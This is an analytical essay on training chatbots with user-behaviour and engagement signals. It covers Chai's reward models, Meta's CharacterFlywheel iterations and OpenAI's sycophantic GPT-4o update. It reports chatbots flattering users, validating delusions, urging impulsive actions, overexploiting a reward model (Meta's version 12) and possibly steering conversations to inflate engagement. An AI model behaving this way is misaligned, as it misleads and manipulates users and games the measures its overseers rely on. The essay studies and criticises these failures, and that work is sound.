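Chai also trained reward models on explicit ratings. The app asked users to rate 5% of answers from one to four stars. Of these ratings, 84.3% were four stars, 10.8% three, 3.1% two and 1.6% one. One reward model predicted whether an answer would get at least two stars, another at least three, and a third all four.

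| Label 1 means | Share of ratings labelled 1 | Change in session length |
|---|---|---|
| Two stars or more | 98.4% | +8.7% (± 2.5) |
| Three stars or more | 95.1% | +9.8% (± 2.6) |
| Four stars | 84.3% | +1.2% (± 2.5) |

The researchers took this to mean that avoiding bad answers matters more than finding excellent ones. They may be right, but contented users may also have pressed four stars by default, in which case the difference between three and four stars depended more on the user than on the answer.

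The gains of 9% or 10% from star ratings are much smaller than the 50.9% from continuation labels, but the comparison is unfair to ratings because there were probably far fewer of them. In a blog post about the same work, Chai Research says that users rated about 1% of messages, which would be half a million in the paper's dataset of 50 million. When Chai trained the no-retry reward on 1.5 million rows, it gained only 8.6%, no better than star ratings did.

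Chai also measured the results by session length, which is very nearly what the continuation reward learns to predict. The paper gives no retention figure for any of the models trained on ratings. The no-retry reward would have looked weak too if Chai had judged it by session length over the month. We therefore can't tell from Chai's experiments whether training on behaviour brings people back more than training on ratings does, although the company had the users and the labels to test this.

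### One row for every answer

A user who receives 200 answers contributes 200 rows to the training data, and a user who receives ten contributes ten. Training minimises the average error over rows, so if user $u$ has $m_u$ of them, her share of the influence on the reward model is

$$w_u = \frac{m_u}{\sum_v m_v}.$$

If 50 people give 200 answers each and 950 people give ten each, the 50 make up 5% of the users but supply 51% of the rows (10,000 of 19,500). These numbers are invented, but conversations on Chai were uneven enough to make a similar imbalance likely. Users who had not paid for the premium service could send at most 70 messages a day, so the heaviest users were probably mostly paying customers.

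Continuation labels make the imbalance worse. Suppose each of these 1,000 people has a single conversation and $K=2$. A heavy user then contributes 198 answers labelled 1 and two labelled 0, while a light user contributes eight labelled 1 and two labelled 0. The heavy users supply 57% of the successes and 5% of the failures, so a reward model learns what a good answer looks like mostly from heavy users and what a bad one looks like almost entirely from light users.

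Best-of-four selection reduces the effect because all four candidates reply to the same user. The reward model can still give the highest score to the candidate most like the long role-plays in its training data, regardless of the user.

The simplest corrections are to weight each row by $1/m_u$, so that every user counts once, or to draw the same number of rows from each user. The Chai paper describes neither. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* takes a similar approach when it measures behaviour, sampling one session per user. Equal weighting discards much of what the data shows about the heaviest users' tastes, which a subscription business may not want to lose. But training on every row without reweighting gives those users' preferences more influence over the chatbot, even if the company never deliberately chose that.

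### What Chai changed later

The blog post describes a larger version of the same system. Chai was then serving over 70 million answers a day, and users regenerated about 20% of them and rewrote about 3% by hand. Chai Research added the rewrites to its list of bad signs, reasoning that someone who rewrites a chatbot's answer has usually retried several times first. The training set grew to 170 million rows. The engineers tried training a separate reward model for each signal and adding the scores, but found this no better than a single model trained on a joint label, so they kept the single model.

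In January 2024 the company turned to mixing chat models. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that randomly picks one of three models, each with 6 to 13 billion parameters, to write each reply. The chosen model receives the whole conversation, including the other two models' replies, so its own replies take on some of their characteristics. On Chai's app, the blend had higher engagement and retention than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which has 175 billion parameters.

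This is limited evidence about the effect of model size, because the test compares a system tuned for Chai's users with one that was not. The small models had extra training on conversations and used best-of-N selection with the 2023 kind of reward model, while GPT-3.5 was accessed through a paid API, apparently without either.

The definition of engagement had also changed. Lu and colleagues count a user as engaged at a given moment if she uses the app shortly before or after it, and they average over everyone in the original group, including people who have left. Their measure therefore combines time spent with retention, and the 2023 test had shown that the two can change independently.

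They also fitted a curve to the ratio $q(k)$ between a model's retention on day $k$ and the control's:

$$\log q(k) = \Delta\zeta + \Delta\beta \log k.$$

Here $\Delta\zeta$ is the model's head start over the control, and $\Delta\beta$ shows whether it loses users more slowly. Vicuna, one of the three small models, started well behind the blend but lost users more slowly. The researchers estimated that it would catch up after about a year, though their published, rounded coefficients imply a month at most. Either way, the models' ranking on day 30 may not hold later.

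By 2025 Chai had largely stopped waiting 30 days to compare models. Beauchamp told Latent Space that the company instead showed users two responses from different models and asked which was better. About 5,000 answers were enough to rank a model, which took about three hours, and the company evaluated 20 to 50 models a day. Chai had thus returned to explicit judgments after setting out to avoid their cost. It still used behaviour to choose individual responses. For each message the system wrote 16 candidates, up from four, and a reward model picked one. Beauchamp's example of a simple target for that model was still whether the user would reply.

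He admits that votes have their own weakness. Users laugh when a chatbot swears, and he says he could make any model 20% funnier just by training it to swear.

Chai has also used retention to judge safety measures. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, tested chatbots on the app with different amounts of moderation. Some moderation could raise retention, but heavy-handed moderation seemed to do harm. It is good if safer chatbots keep more users, but a company that relies on this test has a reason to drop any safeguard that drives users away. In *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023), written when users were having about 2 million conversations a day, the company commits to rigorous moderation and consistent audits.

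Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages between July and September 2025. Belgian newspapers had linked a man's death to the app more than two years earlier. When Chai flagged a message as inappropriate, it switched to a model trained to tell the user so. Chai has since told eSafety that it redirects messages about certain harms as they come in.

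The largest technical change is that Chai now trains the chat model itself. Chai Research's *Applied Research* lists direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model's weights using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and names monetization and engagement as metrics that rise when the AI improves. A June 2025 press release, which the Ohio television station WFMJ carried, claims better day-30 retention for models steered by users' preferences. By November 2026, Chai Research was reporting sustained reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, using ten times the company's earlier computing power. The company's summary gives the algorithms and the base model but not the reward.

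The reward matters more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-four sampling. Best-of-four can only select from answers the chat model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare habit universal unless a penalty prevents this. VoiceRank's *Blurring Reality*, a summary of a sponsored 2025 interview with Chai's founder and engineers, mentions a discussion of what happens when a model trained to maximise engagement starts ending every message with a question. The summary doesn't make clear whether this happened in a Chai model, but Jaques and colleagues' reward-maximising bot learned the same habit in 2019.

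## Training in repeated cycles: Meta's character chatbots

Chai's 2023 experiments trained each reward model once and compared the results. Meta built 15 successive versions of its character chatbots in about a year. After the public launch, it took part of each round's training data from users' conversations with earlier versions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process.

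The chatbots are part of AI Studio, which Meta opened to users in the United States on 29 July 2024 (Meta, 2024). People could create a character with a name and personality, and chat with it or share it on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Launch examples included a stress ball character that helps its user through a bad day at work. In August 2026 Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters, but existing ones stay active and are moving to newer models.

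Nie and colleagues write that their "primary focus is on engagement rather than utility". They mostly pursued engagement indirectly, by asking annotators which of two replies was more engaging and training the chatbots on those choices.

### One round of training

Each round begins with conversations from live traffic, filtered for safety and privacy, and from internal testers who chat with the characters. Annotators choose between two replies to the same message, mainly based on how engaging they are. They also flag replies that break the character's instructions and rewrite some of those replies.

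People often disagree about what is engaging. Meta had three annotators label the same pairs of responses and trained reward models on the labels. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71%. Accuracy stayed around 60% when measured against one annotator picked at random, and guessing would give 50%.

Meta next uses rejection sampling, selecting from candidate replies written by several chat models, including one with 405 billion parameters that is too expensive to serve to the public. It trains the public model, which has 70 billion parameters, on the selected replies. The training data also includes safety examples, examples of search and image generation, and the general data that Meta had used to turn Llama 3.1 into an assistant. Meta then uses a small amount of direct preference optimisation to fix urgent safety and style problems.

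Meta then applies reinforcement learning to fragments of real conversations. It first used an online form of direct preference optimisation and later switched to a variant of GRPO, an algorithm that learns from the scores of all the replies in a group. The switch raised the share of days on which people used the chatbots by about 1.5%. With both methods, Meta trains the model only on the next reply, without simulating the rest of the conversation, so the model never directly learns that a certain reply makes people stay for another hour.

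Finally, Meta compares the new version with the old one using standard benchmarks, side-by-side human judgments and reward-model scores. If the new version passes, Meta runs a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on each version. It uses the result to guide the release and the next round.

The recipe starts from the Llama 3.1 checkpoint, so a new version doesn't appear to start from the previous version's weights. One version's habits can then reach the next only through the conversations, the annotators' choices and the reward models built from them.

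### Breadth and depth

Meta judges its A/B tests by two numbers. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in which a user is active,

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d\in\mathcal{D}} Y_{i,d},$$

where $n$ is the number of users in the group, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of periods (apparently days) in the test week, and $Y_{i,d}$ is 1 if user $i$ was active in period $d$. Engagement depth is average use among the people who used the chatbots at all,

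$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i},$$

where $S_i$ is the user's total for the week, such as messages sent, and $A_i$ is 1 if that total is above zero.

For example, suppose that in one week, one user chats every day and sends 70 messages, a second chats on two days and sends ten, a third chats on one day and sends four, and a fourth doesn't chat. Breadth is 10 active days out of a possible 28, or 36%. Depth is 84 messages divided by the three users who chatted, or 28 messages per user.

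If a new version drives away the person who sent four messages, breadth falls to 32%, but depth rises to 40 because the average no longer includes her. If it instead gets the person who stayed away to send four messages on one day, breadth rises to 39% and depth falls to 22. Depth can therefore rise because a chatbot has lost its lightest users, so it is only meaningful alongside breadth.

Of the two measures, breadth is closer to retention because it counts return visits. But it covers only one week, while Chai measured retention after a month.

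### The eight public releases

The table gives each version's change relative to the model it was tested against, with approximate 95% margins. The last two columns show how often a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's, on conversations from users and from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
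| 8 (Aug 2024) | −0.4% (± 1.3) | +3.5% (± 4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (Sep 2024) | +1.7% (± 1.0) | +1.4% (± 4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (Sep 2024) | +2.1% (± 1.2) | +3.8% (± 3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (Oct 2024) | +4.5% (± 1.0) | +18.2% (± 2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (Nov 2024) | +0.1% (± 0.4) | −2.9% (± 2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (Jan 2025) | +2.1% (± 0.6) | +19.4% (± 2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (Feb 2025) | +8.8% (± 2.4) | +11.2% (± 3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
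| 15 (Mar 2025) | +0.4% (± 0.5) | +5.0% (± 1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements. Including version 8 is generous, because its breadth estimate was slightly negative and its gain in depth could easily be chance. Six versions had at least one gain clearly above zero, which is still a good record for a goal as vague as being engaging.

The two biggest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions. With version 13, people were active on only about 2% more days, but those who used the chatbots did so about a fifth more. Multiplying all eight estimates together would give a total gain of roughly 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. A seven-day test can't show whether the gains compound this way, because people may chat more with a new version merely because it is new. Nie and colleagues also caution that model updates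 don't explain all of the growth in engagement over these months.

Some of the gains came mainly from pictures rather than better conversation. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which accounted for the version's entire 1.7% gain in breadth. In version 10, the chatbot began to send pictures unasked when it predicted that they would enrich the chat, and Nie and colleagues name this as the main source of that version's improvement.

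The training weakened some of the model's other abilities. Before launch, version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0% for Meta's general Llama model of the same size. On MBPP, a test of short programs, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0%. The model also became much better at staying in character, which helps users who write their own characters. The share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

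The appendices list 34 measures across the 15 versions, covering engagement, win rates, style, refusals, language and benchmarks, but none of dependence, loneliness or well-being. The closest is "positive sentiment", which measures how cheerful the chatbot sounds, not how the user feels. It rose from 47% of replies in version 1 to 63% in version 8. Readers cannot tell from the published results whether version 13's extra messages came from people who were having fun or from people who could not stop.

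### Version 12

On user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, the highest win rate in the series. But users visited about as often as before, and depth fell by 2.9%. On internal traffic, the win rate was only 43.7%, so by that measure version 12 was worse than its predecessor.

Nie and colleagues diagnose overfitting, saying that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model overrated because it had been trained on too few similar examples to score them reliably. They also mention heavy use of emojis, which they later reduced by changing the annotation guidelines and the training data. The emoji explanation is hard to reconcile with their appendix, which finds emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies and 27.8% of version 1's, though counts on other prompts may have differed.

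Meta then decided that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally at 60%, and that a large gap between user and internal traffic was a warning. Very high win rates are suspect because a sudden jump is more likely to come from an error in the reward model than from the chatbot suddenly becoming more engaging.

The evidence for the limit is weak. Version 11 reached 66.5% on user traffic and was one of the most successful releases. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 respected the limit, but their appendix gives version 14 a win rate of 68.1%, and that version had the largest gain in breadth. Version 12 stands out for the gap between its win rates on the two kinds of traffic, which was 27 points, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. The gap looks like a better warning sign than the win rate, although one failure is little evidence for setting a threshold.

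A win rate and an A/B test can disagree even when the reward model is accurate. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, notes that a win rate compares two models on the same messages, whereas in an A/B test each model faces the messages that users send in response to its own replies. Her example is an assistant that writes emails. Two models each produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but one writes more excellent drafts and is better at difficult requests. Its users are impressed and bring it harder problems, so in the next round it succeeds on 72% of requests, against 83% for the weaker model, whose users have stuck to routine emails.

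The same mechanism can inflate a model's results. Li notes that a model can raise its average by steering people towards requests it already handles well. On a character app, a chatbot could nudge every conversation towards romance because romantic conversations run long. Depth would rise even if the replies were no better for the conversation the user originally wanted. Breaking the results down by type of conversation would help to detect this.

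### Four biases in the user signals

Meta also trained models to predict user behaviour directly, including whether the user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. In a small study, these models' scores agreed closely with those of the reward model built on annotators' choices, but Nie and colleagues judged the models unfit for reinforcement learning for four reasons.

The first is delayed feedback. When a request is unclear, a good chatbot asks what the user means. Users tend to give the thumbs-up later, to the answer that resolves the request. A model trained on thumbs-ups therefore learns to favour a long answer over a clarifying question.

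Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of conversations, among the thank-yous and good-nights, and this ending bias leads the reward model to score flattery highly. Nie and colleagues liken this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Han and colleagues had found a similar pattern with hearts on Meta's general assistant, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. After training on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to as much as 2.8%, and the chatbot ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question.

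Third, the ratio of positive to negative labels differs between uses. Suppose users continue after 90% of replies in romantic role-play and 50% of replies to image requests, and that the two uses are equally common. A reward model that predicts users will always continue after role-play replies, and guesses for image requests, is right 70% of the time without having learned to tell good replies from bad ones.

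The last problem is confounding context. A user who was already delighted three messages ago will probably stay delighted, so the reward model gives the latest reply a higher score because of her earlier mood.

The first two of these are faults of the thumbs-up, which is an explicit rating, so Meta's experience is poor evidence that ratings are safer rewards than user behaviour. If anything, the two have opposite effects, since training on hearts led one Meta chatbot to wrap conversations up, while a reward for continuing would encourage it to prolong them.

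Meta kept the user-signal models as extra scores for ranking candidates in rejection sampling, which is less risky than using them in reinforcement learning. The candidates all answer the same message, so a bonus for romance or for the user's good mood mostly cancels out. A bonus for flattery still affects the ranking, but flattery is less likely to become a fixed habit.

Without these signals, reinforcement learning still rewarded engagement. The main reward came from annotators' choices of the more engaging reply, and the tests of each version measured active days and use.

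### Why fresh conversations helped

In one A/B test, Meta trained two copies of the same checkpoint with reinforcement learning, one on recent conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on recent conversations achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

Recent data matters partly because each training example contains the chatbot's own earlier replies. If those come from an old version, the new model is trained to continue conversations it would never have had. Recent examples also show the chatbot's current mistakes. Reward models also become less accurate on newer data. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of pairs from that September batch, but on only 55.8% of pairs from November. For pairs collected during interactive chats, agreement fell from 61% to 50%, which is no better than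 chance.

Nie and colleagues provide direct evidence that a quirk can also pass from one version's conversations into the next version's behaviour without being rewarded. They removed every emoji from the text that the reward model saw, so that it could not reward them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They concluded that the chatbot was copying its own earlier turns in the training conversations, and they began to clean those turns before training.

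Meta chose training conversations where the reward scores of different candidate replies varied most. It had considered choosing those with the lowest scores, on the theory that these were the hardest. However, long conversations got low scores regardless of quality, and selecting this way would have included four times too many role-play and romantic conversations.

### Learning from the users who stayed

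Live traffic comes only from people who still use the product. Someone who found version 8 too gushing and left contributes no conversations to version 9 and cannot lower its A/B test results. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of how predictions change the data that later models learn from, calls this a sampling feedback loop. In extreme cases, a whole group disappears from the training data.

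The basic theory predates chatbots. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model the number of users $\lambda_k$ in group $k$ from one round of training to the next as

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\bigl(\mathcal{R}_k(\theta^{(t)})\bigr) + b_k.$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_k$ is how badly model $\theta^{(t)}$ serves the group, $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as service gets worse, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. Each new model minimises the average error over the users present at the time.

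In the simplest case, one group wants the model to output 1, which could represent long affectionate replies, and the other wants −1, which could represent short dry ones. The error is the squared distance between the output and what the user wanted. With equal groups, the model outputs 0 and everyone is equally dissatisfied. This balance is unstable. If the first group is slightly larger, the output moves towards 1, more of that group stays, and the output moves further. When the fraction who stay is $e^{-\text{error}}$, a small imbalance grows by a factor of $3/e$, or about 10%, per round. Eventually the model outputs almost exactly 1, and only $e^{-4}$, about 2%, of the second group remain from one round to the next. Nobody intended to exclude them, and a company tracking average satisfaction would see it rise throughout.

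Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that began equally accurate for two groups of equal size. After 500 rounds, almost nobody from one group was left. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) derives the same kind of spiral for products, such as speech recognition, that people abandon after too many errors.

Meta's process differs from this model in ways that should weaken the loop. Annotators choose the better reply, so users who leave stop influencing which conversations the chatbot trains on, but they don't lose all influence over how quality is judged. Instagram also supplies many newcomers, and a language model can adapt to the person it is talking to, while the model in the example must give everyone the same number. The A/B tests lack this protection because breadth and depth are averages over the people who turn up, and can't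 be used to tell whether a type of user has stopped coming.

Competition may soften the harm. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) studied several services that each retrain on their own users, while users move to whichever serves them best. Each group of users ends up with a single service, and overall prediction error is lower than with one service for everybody. Someone who dislikes gushing characters may therefore find a drier chatbot elsewhere. But a service that specialises in people who want company all night could also count as a success if the standard is lower prediction error.

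All of this assumes that people know what they want and keep wanting it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences change. In each round, users pick their favourite of several outputs, the next model trains on those picks, and users' tastes then shift a little towards what that model produces. If the models train only on the picks, an output with a large enough head start takes over completely, and tastes settle on it too.

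Slight preferences add up over repeated training, even without the drift in tastes. Say a chatbot writes half its replies in a warm style and half in a plain one, and users choose the warm reply in 55% of the pairs that contain one of each. After one round of training on the chosen replies, 52.5% are warm. After 15 rounds, matching the number of versions Meta had, 82% are warm, although the users' preference is no stronger. If a fifth of the training data instead comes from a fixed outside source that is half warm and half plain, the share of warm replies settles at about 60%. Wei and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough outside data in every round, the system reaches the same end point wherever it starts. Their experiments used image generators and a small language model trained on news, with simulated preferences.

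Meta's mixture includes this sort of outside data, namely safety examples and the general Llama material, and starting each version from the Llama checkpoint should also pull it back toward that checkpoint. But Meta tuned the proportions for performance, which it measured mainly by engagement. If users gradually came to prefer the style the chatbots had taught them to expect, breadth and depth would rise, and the change would count as an improvement.

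## Choosing between model versions by return visits: ChatGPT in 2025

Meta's A/B test showed that the reward model had overrated version 12. In April 2025, OpenAI's A/B test instead favored a version that the company withdrew within days of release because it flattered people so heavily. It was a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users came back to it more often, according to employees who later spoke to the New York Times. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters who investigated the episode describe return visits as a training reward. But a company that chooses between finished versions by their return rates can still push its model towards bringing users back, even if it never trains on return visits.

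### The arithmetic of picking a winner

Suppose a company trains ten candidate versions, tries each on a random group of users and releases the one with the highest return rate. If return rates are normally distributed across candidates, the released version's rate will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the average candidate's.

Now take some other trait, such as how often a version flatters its users, and suppose that across candidates it has a correlation $\rho$ with returns. If the relationship is linear, a candidate whose return score is $R$ has an expected flattery score of $\rho R$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the winner's expected flattery is

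$$\rho \cdot \mathbb{E}[\max(R_1,\dots,R_{10})] = 0.5 \times 1.54 = 0.77$$

standard deviations above the average candidate. If the average candidate flatters in 10% of its replies, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the winner flatters in about 11.5%. If the next ten candidates scatter around that winner in the same way, and so on, five rounds bring the figure to about 18%, although the engineers never rewarded flattery.

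Extra rounds of selection matter more than extra candidates. With five versions to choose from instead of ten, selection still raises flattery by 0.58 standard deviations, and with 100 it raises flattery by 1.25. The gains from each round add up, so a company that often chooses among a few versions can move a trait further than one that chooses once among many.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, some of which favor a larger effect. The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, since no company has published the correlation between flattery and returns across its versions. The calculation also assumes that the test measures return rates without error. If half of the variation in measured rates were chance, the rise per round would fall from 0.77 to 0.54. The correlation would probably weaken, and might reverse, once a chatbot flattered enough to annoy people. Even if every assumption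 held, 0.77 would be an average. In about a fifth of rounds the winner would flatter less than the average candidate, so someone who studied a single release could easily conclude that the selection had no effect on flattery.

The most doubtful assumption for ChatGPT is that each round starts from the last winner. OpenAI's fuller account of the April update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that every major update involves new post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Engineers often test many small training changes separately and then combine them. A winning version's weights may therefore not carry over to the next version, but the training changes that produced it can. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

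### The update of 25 April

According to OpenAI, its reinforcement learning combines reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules for the model, and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

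OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users. It says it looks at thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and "usage patterns" in such tests, but it does not specify the patterns. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and the release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI still launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and has since called this the wrong decision.

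The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The update made ChatGPT more likely to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, and that this was controversial among researchers who saw no reason to care. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

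Engineers made many versions of the April update and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They didn't filter for flattery, so the remaining versions could still differ in how much they flattered users. A version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had warned that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

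These accounts are consistent. "Usage patterns" could easily include daily returns, and the testers who felt something was off are presumably the Model Behavior team. But OpenAI has not confirmed that HH had a higher return rate, and the employees did not say how much higher it was or how much it counted in the decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that returns helped HH win, but not that engineers trained it with returns as the goal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises their investigation, goes further and states that OpenAI optimised the chatbot specifically to boost interaction.

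The withdrawal also solved less of the problem than it appeared to. OpenAI described the restored version, GG, as more balanced. But GG dated from late March, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had just complained in public that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT's users therefore had HH for only a few days but used GG, which had a milder form of the same fault, for months.

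### Why the ratings and the returns agreed

The clearest fault in training came from explicit ratings rather than an engagement metric. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings pushed the model towards agreeable answers. The A/B test should have caught this, but it relied on more ratings and, if the employees are right, on return visits. Both favoured the flattering version.

A second check adds little if it fails for the same reason as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that ratings and return visits would each pass a bad version 20% of the time. Both would pass it only 4% of the time if their errors were independent, but could do so nearly 20% of the time if both go wrong because people enjoy flattery. The company would then be much more confident than it should be. Meta created a similar dependence when it preferred hearts to thumbs-ups partly because hearts predicted retention better.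 Higher retention could then hardly count as independent evidence that hearts were a good reward.

The most vocal users disliked HH as soon as it came out, but the A/B test had not revealed the problem. One likely reason is that a person in the test sees only her own conversations. If a chatbot tells her that her business idea is brilliant, she may believe it. After the release, people could compare conversations and see that the chatbot praised everyone this way. It told one user, who had mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", that the idea had potential. An A/B test also averages across users, so a few horrified users count no more than a few delighted ones.

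OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days of the rollback. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not say how it would measure this. Return visits are an obvious candidate, because they come later than a thumbs-up and OpenAI already tracks them. But according to the employees, HH had also done better on daily returns, so judging it by returns during an A/B test, instead of by thumbs ratings, would not have prevented the release.

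In its second account, OpenAI committed to a stronger remedy, which was to treat personality and sycophancy problems as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. By the earlier arithmetic, if the company rejects every candidate that flatters more than average and then picks the best of the rest on returns, the winner flatters about 0.6 standard deviations less than the average candidate instead of 0.77 more. But its return score averages only about 0.6, compared with 1.54 without the check. The check would therefore remove more than half of the product team's expected gain every round, which helps explain why the team responsible for the model's tone might lose the argument.

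### OpenAI's case that returning shows usefulness

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on 4 August, OpenAI rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success and wrote that it cared more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that "often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." The same day, it started showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that safety researchers had suggested the reminders months earlier, after a study with MIT of how ChatGPT affects its users' emotional well-being, but that some colleagues thought the study too small and the idea was not taken up.

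The one behavioural measure the post keeps is whether people return "daily, weekly, or monthly". OpenAI says it pays attention to this because it shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It adds that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will choose to subscribe long term, so the company's interests match theirs.

Return visits are a better guide than session length to whether an assistant is useful. Coming back takes some effort, and users can easily switch to another chatbot. By the next morning, the woman with the landlord may also know whether the letter worked, which she could not have known when she pressed the thumbs-up. A chatbot also cannot directly raise its return rate by dragging out a session.

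Giving up time spent as a target does little to limit the pursuit of return visits. Chai's no-retry reward, for example, raised retention while barely lengthening sessions. A company could keep OpenAI's promise about time spent and still choose every release by how many users it brings back.

OpenAI's argument that finishing a task can reduce the time a user spends in ChatGPT also applies to visits. One example in its post is a user who wants to understand her lab results. If ChatGPT explains them well and she knows what to ask her doctor, she may not need it again that week. If it leaves her worried, she may be back that evening and twice the next day. Return visits are probably a much better sign of usefulness for someone with new work every day, such as a programmer.

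HH is a more direct test. If the employees are right, it brought people back more often, yet OpenAI decided that it was worse. OpenAI could answer that daily returns during a short test are a poor guide to monthly ones, and that people would have tired of the flattery. XiaoIce's designers relied on a similar hope when they averaged session length over several months. HH wasn't available long enough to test this. GG was tested for longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that a series of updates in early 2025 increased ChatGPT's usage while making it act like a friend and confidant. Usage was growing for many reasons, but there is no sign that the flattery drove users away in large numbers.

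Even if OpenAI is right that returns reflect usefulness, it can be wrong to select on them, because doing so can also increase flattery. Suppose that usefulness and flattery are unrelated and that each has a correlation of 0.5 with returns. Picking the version with the most returns out of ten then raises both by an average of 0.77 standard deviations. If the correlations are 0.7 for usefulness and 0.3 for flattery, usefulness rises by 1.08 and flattery by 0.46. To tell the two gains apart, OpenAI needs a separate measure of whether people got done what they came for. Its post puts that aim first but does not include such a measure.

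### User signals after GPT-5

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less inclined to validate its users and pushed back against delusions. Many users found it cold, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message, which four employees described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

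Daily active users and retention are different measures, since a company can also add daily users by attracting new ones. The goal also isn't evidence that anyone chose a model for its return rate. But people choosing between two versions can tell from it which result their managers will look for.

In early December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, that he told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The signals the article describes are mostly explicit judgments rather than behaviour: one-click feedback, and choices between two answers that ChatGPT shows side by side millions of times a day. Altman's example of success was reaching the top of LM Arena, a public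 site where visitors vote between two models' answers.

People who worked on the training told Schechner and colleagues that OpenAI called using these choices "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena. One person said the effect on daily users was "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

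This is the best evidence, though second-hand, that a reward made entirely of ratings can increase return visits without making a model much more capable. A dashboard of daily users does not separate the effect of the training from everything else that made GPT-4o popular, including its ability to handle speech and images. Tests of science and reasoning can also miss real improvements, such as better help with emails, that may give users good reason to return. An A/B comparison of two otherwise identical models, one trained with LUPO and one without, would answer the question, but OpenAI has not published one.

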